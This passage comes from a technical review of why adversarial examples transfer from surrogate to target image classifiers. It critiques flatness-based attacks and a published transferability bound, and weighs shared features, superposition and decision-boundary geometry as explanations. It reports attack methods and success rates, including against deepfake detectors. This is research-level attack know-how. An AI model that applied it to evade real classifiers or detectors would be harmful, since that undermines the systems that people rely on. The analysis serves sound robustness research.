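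| RAP | 0.065 | 0.394 | 79.6% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.394 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 0.063 | 0.394 | 94.0% |

VNI corrects the gradient using gradients at random nearby points. Its examples had almost five times the loss slope of RAP's, yet they transferred slightly better. RAP's and NCS's examples had almost the same slope, but their success rates differed by 14 points. RAP's examples were also flatter than PGN's by this measure, but transferred about 10 points less often on both surrogates. Unlike RAP, VNI, NCS and PGN use gradients from many random neighbours at each step.

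The standard deviation is also a weak measure because it varied by only about 4% across all nine attacks, while the success rate ranged from 58% to 94%. A rank correlation doesn't show this because it uses only the order of the values. The sampling radius was 0.5, which is eight times the attack's budget on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1. Sampling with noise that large may give little information about the loss close to the example.

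A better test would compare examples made by running the same attack on the same image from different random starting points. If the flatter examples transferred better than sharper ones with an equally high surrogate loss, averaging couldn't explain the difference.

### A theoretical objection

In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the belief that flatter adversarial examples necessarily transfer better. Let D(x) = ℓₜ(x) − ℓₛ(x) be the difference between the target's and the surrogate's loss at the same image. An attack that works on the surrogate can fail on the target if this difference is strongly negative at the adversarial example. Their theorem limits its average square by the sum of three parts:

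1. Model difference at the clean image: the average of D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖²
2. First-order gradient: (1 + C) times the average of ‖δ‖²‖∇ℓₛ(x + δ)‖²
3. Second-order gradient: twice the average of ‖δ‖² Σᵢ |∂²ℓₛ(x + δ)/∂xᵢ²|

C is a constant that depends on the distribution of images. The attacker can't change the first part much once the surrogate, target and budget are fixed. The second part is small when the surrogate's loss has a small gradient at the adversarial example. Fan and colleagues judge flatness by this part alone. They argue that a flat example can still have a large third part, so flatness doesn't guarantee transfer.

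They illustrate the point with the function sin(x²), whose slope is 2x·cos(x²). At the peak near x = 1.25, the slope is zero but the second derivative has a magnitude of 6.3. At x ≈ 0.81, the slope is 1.3 and the second derivative is zero. Minimising the slope's magnitude alone could therefore lead to the first point, although the sum of the two magnitudes is much smaller at the second.

Although the gradient is zero at the peak at 1.25, the region around it isn't flat in the sense that RAP and PGN use. Only 0.2 units to the right, the size of the slope is 1.5. Both methods check the surroundings of a point, so an attacker using either one would notice this.

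### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is meant for small perturbations, because its proof uses a linear approximation of the losses over the whole of δ. At the usual budget and image size, ‖δ‖² can reach 593. If it does, and the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example has length 1, the second part alone is at least 593, which allows a loss difference of 24. By comparison, guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. Fan and colleagues reply that attacks consist of many small steps, but their proof treats δ as a single step.

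The theorem also assumes that the surrogate is "ResNet-like", which here means that each layer is a linear operation followed by a ReLU. Neither the assumption nor the proof involves residual connections, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a residual surrogate to behave differently from a VGG.

Another assumption is that the adversarial example never has a higher loss on the target than on the surrogate. This can fail when, for example, the target is a copy of the surrogate with all its scores multiplied by ten. Every successful example then transfers, but its loss is often much higher on the target. A large difference in loss therefore doesn't always mean poor transfer.

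The proof also has problems that affect the argument about flatness. Fan and colleagues assume that the two networks' gradients at the adversarial example never point in opposing directions, meaning that their inner product is not negative. The squared difference between the gradients is then at most the sum of their squared lengths:

‖∇ℓₜ − ∇ℓₛ‖² = ‖∇ℓₜ‖² + ‖∇ℓₛ‖² − 2∇ℓₜ·∇ℓₛ ≤ ‖∇ℓₜ‖² + ‖∇ℓₛ‖²

The rest of their argument requires only this. The second-order part appears because they replace the last term, which can only lower the total, with a positive quantity. Their own assumptions therefore give a tighter bound without the second-order part, but their case against flatness depends on that part.

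Two other steps in the proof appear to be wrong. The proof treats C as at most 1, but the assumption that adversarial examples are less common in nature than clean images requires C to be at least 1, and C could be enormous. The proof also relies on the inequality ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² ≤ ‖a − b‖², which fails when a = 2 and b = 1, because the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.

Even a correct upper bound couldn't show that flatness fails to help, because it only limits how large the difference in loss can be, and the actual difference may be far smaller. If anything, a bound that contains the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example suggests that flatness is one of several things that matter. The narrower conclusion that flatness doesn't guarantee transfer is true, but the clean image already shows that.

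### An attack that seeks a wider flat region

The attack that Fan and colleagues derive from their theorem, TPA, looks for a flat region too. It maximises

ℓₛ(x′) − λ · (average of ‖∇ℓₛ(x′ + u)‖)

where u is random noise of up to 16/255 per pixel. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Ge and colleagues, which they describe as penalising the gradient only at the adversarial example. But PGN also uses the gradients at random points around the example, and at distances of up to 48/255. The main difference is that TPA takes the loss at the example itself, while PGN takes it at the random points.

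TPA did very well in their tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled a vision transformer on 93.5% of the images, compared with 62.6% for RAP. They didn't compare it with PGN, the most similar attack.

One of Fan and colleagues' additional tests gives useful evidence about flatness, because success rose and then fell as they increased λ from 0.1 to 10. With a very small λ, TPA is close to an ordinary attack without averaging. The penalty adds only differences between gradients at neighbouring points, so whatever those gradients have in common cancels out. Simple averaging is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement than it is for PGN. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the flatter surroundings, which they think help the attack avoid sharp regions specific to the surrogate.

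### Deceptive flatness

The residual perturbation attack by Peng and colleagues (2025) also searches for flat regions, as does the method in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. That paper distinguishes two kinds of flatness around an adversarial example. Zeroth-order flatness, which RAP tries to limit, is the largest drop in loss within a given distance of the example. First-order flatness, which PGN tries to limit, is that distance times the largest gradient within it. For both, a lower value means a flatter region.

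"Deceptive flatness" refers to a small flat patch with steep surroundings. An attack might settle there because the gradients it checks are small. The formal measure of first-order flatness would detect the steep part if the neighbourhood included it, but an attacker can miss it by using too small a neighbourhood or sampling too few points.

The paper proposes limiting a weighted average of the two measures, and supports this with a bound. In terms of the loss of the correct label, the bound is

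average target loss near x′ ≥ surrogate loss at x′ − flatness measure − largest gap between the two networks' losses near x′

The attack can't control the gap between the two networks' losses, so the bound guarantees transfer only between networks whose losses are already similar. The bound also doesn't show that flatness helps at the example itself, because the target's loss there is at least the surrogate's loss minus the gap, whether or not the region is flat. The flatness measure appears only because the bound also covers the neighbouring points.

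The attack built on this theory, AFA, calculates gradients at four points for each random sample. The first version used the gradient at the sampled point plus a small correction for flatness. The final version also adds the gradients at the other three points, which greatly improved transfer. With the paper's settings, the flatness correction moves the weights of the four gradients away from 1 by at most 0.002. The attack is therefore in effect averaging gradients, although the flatness measures still influence which points it uses.

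A similar objection applies to NCS. Qiu and colleagues maximise the average loss at nearby points minus the loss's standard deviation, but they weight the standard deviation by only about 0.0006. Increasing this weight made transfer worse for most targets. The success of NCS is therefore good evidence that raising the average loss around an example helps transfer, but much weaker evidence that making the loss uniform there does.

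AFA had a 95.2% success rate when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 90.5% for PGN, but it needs 800 gradients per image, twice as many as PGN. The rankings also vary between papers. On the same pair of networks, Qiu and colleagues report 91.2% for NCS and 90.6% for PGN, while *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports 82.5% for NCS.

### Flatness, higher loss and averaging

Averaging gradients and looking for flat regions partly overlap as strategies. Averaging smooths the surrogate's loss, which lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones. It therefore gives the attacker a less noisy direction at every step and also favors ending at a wide peak.

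Qin and colleagues provide a partial control for averaging. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50, they compared RAP with an attack that averaged gradients over ten random resizings of the image, which needs a similar number of gradients per step:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Baseline with averaging | 76.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |
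| Baseline with RAP | 78.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% |
| Both | 86.1% | 79.5% | 32.8% |

Averaging over resizings can't explain RAP's gain, especially on Inception-v3. But the baseline already included one random resizing per step, and adding noise to the pixels, as PGN does, may work better than resizing. RAP also takes its gradient at a point where the surrogate is less wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

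We found no experiment that compares flat and sharp adversarial examples with the same surrogate loss and the same amount of gradient averaging. The evidence supports using information from a wide area around the example, but without such a comparison it doesn't show how much the flatness of the end point contributes to transfer.

### What this implies for the natural loss

All these attacks leave the surrogate unchanged, so they can't show that a flatter natural loss would help. They are indirectly related to it because they use such large neighbourhoods. Any two images within the attacker's budget differ by at most 32/255 per pixel. PGN samples points up to 48/255 from the current example, so its neighbourhood contains every image the attacker could have chosen, including the clean one. If the surrogate's gradient were already steady over that whole region, the attack would have less noise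 to average away. A small gradient or Hessian at the clean image doesn't ensure smoothness over such long distances.

There is little sign that residual connections provide this kind of smoothness. If they did, RAP should help less on a residual surrogate than on a VGG, but it helped more. Averaged over three targets, it improved the attack without momentum by 15.9 points for ResNet-50 and 1.2 for VGG-16. With momentum, the gains were 15.4 and 13.0 points. The comparison is rough because the targets differed and some success rates were already high.

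Qiu and colleagues measured the loss around finished adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and on Inception-v3, which has no residual connections. For all nine attacks, the slope of the loss was steeper on ResNet-50. However, the standard deviation of the loss was less than half as large on ResNet-50 as on Inception-v3. Which network has the flatter loss around adversarial examples therefore depends on the measure.

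## What else could explain transfer?

Smoothing a surrogate's loss can help an attacker find a direction in which both the surrogate and the target can be fooled, but only if such a direction already exists. Rival explanations of transfer mostly concern where this shared direction comes from. The proposed sources are features that networks learn from similar data, decision boundaries that lie close together, and similarities between a particular surrogate and target.

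### Fragile features that networks share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks trained on similar data learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Formally, a feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

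A two-pixel case of the Gaussian model in the same paper shows how such features lead to transfer. The first pixel equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second equals a tenth of the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first pixel alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the second alone 98%. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 barely weakens the first, but can move the second pixel's average for the positive class from 0.1 to −0.1, so that it points to the wrong label. The most accurate linear classifier weights each pixel by its mean divided by its variance, here 1 and 40, so its gradient lies almost entirely along the second pixel. Any two such classifiers trained on enough of this data end up with nearly the same gradient and share adversarial examples. Their scores are linear, so this transfer doesn't depend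 on curvature.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the result looks like a photograph of a dog with the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels:

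| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. Every dog image, for example, gets the same wrong label there, so a network that relied on the visible animal would do worse than guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

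To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this correlation, but five architectures are few, and any other similarity to ResNet-50 could have produced it. They also cite a converse result by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a network couldn't learn to classify well from them.

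Shared features can't explain every difference in transfer between surrogates. When Zhang and colleagues penalised input gradients, the training data stayed the same and the alignment hardly changed, yet transfer rose by 22 points on one target. The features might still have changed in a way that alignment at the clean image doesn't capture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, training that makes a network slightly more robust could also strengthen the patterns it shares with ordinary networks.

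### Features that interfere with one another

A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using a vector of 512 numbers, so the directions that represent the classes can't all be at right angles. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that superposition creates adversarial examples because a change meant for one feature also affects others. It also argues that networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways, which could explain why the same adversarial examples fool them.

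Their basic synthetic model compresses the input x to h = Wₑx and computes the class scores as W_d h. To raise the score of class k relative to class j within an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where wₖ and wⱼ are rows of W_d. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. As the arrangement of features became more similar across models, the transfer success rate rose from 5% to 98%.

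The scores in the basic model are linear in the input, so they have no curvature, however the model arranges its features. Transfer there depends on how well the directions match. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that their account complements others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes, from toy models and a ResNet-18, that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

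### Decision boundaries that lie close together

An adversarial example transfers if it crosses the target's decision boundary as well as the surrogate's. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) plotted these boundaries around one photograph for three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The region that each network labelled correctly had nearly the same outline for all five, and was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction.

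VGG-16 also had a small hole inside this region where it alone gave a wrong label, so an adversarial example that ends there fools no other network. Smoothing might remove this kind of surrogate-specific irregularity, because averaging the loss over a neighbourhood would fill in a small hole but barely move the outer boundary. Similar boundaries and smoothness can therefore both help adversarial examples transfer.

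Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. On MNIST, an image had to move an average L2 distance of 1.64 towards a neural network's adversarial example to reach that network's boundary. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained. The attack could move an image by up to 5, so most perturbations went far enough to cross both boundaries. The boundaries of different models were also close in random directions and in directions towards images of other classes. The main exception was an SVM surrogate, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps between boundaries.

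Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 perturbations per image fooled the first, and 24.87 of those also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. They conclude that the adversarial regions of different networks have many dimensions and overlap.

The method makes these counts hard to interpret. If a perturbation succeeds whenever it achieves at least a fraction α of the largest possible first-order gain, then the number of orthogonal perturbations that succeed is 1/α², rounded down. A linear classifier whose boundary is one fifth of the budget away has 25 of them, each with a cosine of 0.2 to the same gradient. Doubling the budget gives 100. A large count can therefore come from one shared direction and a large budget, without the models sharing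 many separate weaknesses.

Geometry far from the natural images may matter too. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. That could explain why every image has adversarial examples nearby, but not why different networks share them. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, suggest that different networks' decision boundaries agree best near natural images, so attacks that drift away from those images stop transferring.

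### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

Similarity between two models is symmetric, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues object that transfer is not. In their text, they compare a success rate of 58.7% from DenseNet-121 to VGG13 with 19.1% in the other direction, but the first figure comes from an iterative attack and the second from a one-step attack. With the iterative attack in both directions, the rates are 58.7% and 15.9%. With the one-step attack, they are 47.6% and 19.1%. Transfer is asymmetric under both attacks, and the gap for the iterative attack is larger than the text suggests.

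However, this doesn't rule out similarity as a cause. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, have gradients with a cosine of 0.5, and the L2 budget is 1. If every image lies 0.3 from A's boundary and 0.7 from B's, then perturbations along B's gradient always fool A, and perturbations along A's gradient never fool B. The similarity is the same in both directions, but A is easier to fool. The surrogates may also differ in quality, for instance because one has a noisier gradient.

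The published success rates can test this reply. Suppose that the odds of success (successes per failure) are the product of a factor for the surrogate, a factor for the target, and a factor for the pair's similarity, which is the same in both directions. Then, for any three networks, the product of the odds for A to B, B to C and C to A should equal the product for A to C, C to B and B to A, because both products include the same pairs and use each network once as surrogate and once as target.

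The iterative results come close to this. For ResNet-101, VGG16 and DenseNet-121, the two products are 0.138 and 0.151. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested two networks from each of three families, which gives eight loops with one network per family. In all eight, the smaller product is at least four fifths of the larger, but within single pairs the odds in the two directions differ by up to a factor of 9.6. A symmetric similarity therefore fits these data well if networks can also differ in how good they are as surrogates and how hard they are as targets. The test can't show whether DenseNet-121 is a better surrogate than VGG13 or just a harder target, because either would produce the same asymmetry. Smoothness could help make a network a good surrogate, but so could other properties.

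### What the surrogate and the target have in common

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated several kinds of similarity in a large experiment. They trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated faces, combining six architectures (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Then they tried every network as a surrogate against every other one, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs. The budget was 8/255. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods. The other, CW-EOT, averages over ten slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image at each step. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with the other measured properties held fixed:

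| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All six backbones contain residual connections, so the presence of these connections alone can't explain the differences. The effect of pretraining and training data fits the theory of shared features. The effect of a shared backbone suggests that architecture also influences which directions a network is sensitive to.

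The contrast between the two attacks is relevant to smoothness because CW-EOT's averaging may remove the parts of the gradient that are specific to one network and keep the parts that come from the data. If so, a shared backbone should matter less under CW-EOT than under AutoAttack, and shared data should matter more, which is the pattern in the table. But CW-EOT differs from AutoAttack in other ways, such as pushing each image past the surrogate's boundary by a set margin. Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or internal representations, and they trained each combination only once, so the averaging is just one possible reason.

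A poorly matched surrogate can make the target look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a single surrogate fooled the target on an average of 7.21% of images with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. The average rose to 64.48% when they counted an image as a success if either attack worked from any permitted surrogate, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or its full training data. An attacker would need feedback from the target to know which of these examples had worked.

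### Smooth surrogates with the wrong direction

To first order, the gain from a transferred L2 perturbation is proportional to the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the two gradients are at right angles, nothing transfers to first order, even if the surrogate is perfectly smooth. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case where this happens even though the two networks compute exactly the same function.

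Let the first network turn an image into internal features φ(x) and compute the score w·φ(x). The second network has the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so its score is always the same. Any perturbation of the image affects both networks equally. But suppose the attacker adds a perturbation directly to the internal features. The best one for the first network points along w, and in the second network it achieves

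w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

of the original effect, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, this averages zero, and with 512 features its typical size is only about 0.035. The score is linear in the perturbed features, so both networks are perfectly smooth in that space, yet almost nothing transfers.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of CIFAR-10 images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the surrogate. Perturbations of internal features transferred much less, though the drop was smallest for first-layer features. In language models, perturbations of the internal representation did transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, where the cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9. They mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models,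 where it was below 0.05.

Ordinary input perturbations can fail to transfer in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they changed two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. Only the quadratic classifier could use this pattern. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples no longer transferred in either direction. The linear classifier's score had no curvature before or after the change, so smoothness can't explain why its examples stopped transferring.

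The data alone can supply a useful attack direction, without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues took images of threes and sevens and moved each one a distance of 4 towards the opposite class, parallel to the line between the average three and the average seven. This cut the accuracy of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

### Gradients that are almost orthogonal

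The measurements by Liu and colleagues look like a counterexample at first. The gradients of their five ImageNet networks had average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, which they describe as almost orthogonal, yet a single step along one network's gradient fooled the others on 75% to 93% of the images.

But the perturbations were very large. Their root-mean-square change of about 23.5 brightness levels corresponds to an L2 length of about 36, for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of that length moves the image about 0.7 along the target's gradient. This is not negligible, because perturbations of length about 2 were enough to fool these networks directly. Two random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the gradients were more aligned than random directions would be. When Liu and colleagues transferred the small perturbations, at most 16%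 succeeded.

The size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the result either, since random noise of the same strength caused errors on only about 14% to 33% of the images. But the first-order estimate is rough at such distances because the gradient can change direction along the way. Moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient at first makes the correct label more likely, but in the plot by Liu and colleagues it still led to a wrong label sooner than moving in a random direction.

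The target's curvature can also raise its loss when its gradient is exactly orthogonal to the surrogate's. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, so a perturbation orthogonal to the target's gradient cannot lower the loss. The same is true of random noise orthogonal to that gradient. To do better than noise, an attack must find directions in which the target's loss curves strongly, which again requires the surrogate and the target to have something in common.

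### Observations that would separate the explanations

Shared features could explain why two networks have an adversarial direction in common, and smoothness could explain how well an attack finds that direction and keeps to it. These are mostly separate questions, but the two explanations compete when we ask why one surrogate is better than another. Residual surrogates may do better than VGGs because their gradients are steadier, or because they resemble the many targets that also have residual connections. Slightly robust surrogates may do better because their loss is smoother, or because they learn features that more networks use.

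An experiment could vary both factors by training surrogates on data that share many, few or none of the target's fragile features, with and without a penalty on the input gradient. If smoothing works by removing noise, it should help more when the networks share more features. In the earlier example, averaging 20 noisy gradients raised the cosine with the shared direction from 0.32 to 0.83. If the shared part of each gradient were a tenth as long, the cosine would rise only from 0.03 to 0.15, and with no shared part it would stay at zero. If a gradient penalty improved transfer just as much when the networks shared almost no features, noise removal would not explain the improvement.

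If a perturbation adds features of a particular class, different networks should give the image the same wrong label, whereas an image that is only pushed out of the correct class's region could get any wrong label. In a one-step attack from VGG-16, Liu and colleagues found that VGG-16 and a second network gave the same wrong label to 15% to 21% of the images that fooled both. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, although some labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle", are common mistakes for many images. In their targeted attacks from a single surrogate, another network gave the attacker's chosen label to at most 5% of the examples. Springer and colleagues used stronger attacks and reached 77.9% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, so the low figure partly reflects a weak attack. Comparing how often networks agree on the wrong label under attacks from smooth and rough surrogates, at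 equal overall success rates, would help show whether smoothing makes perturbations carry more of the features that networks share.
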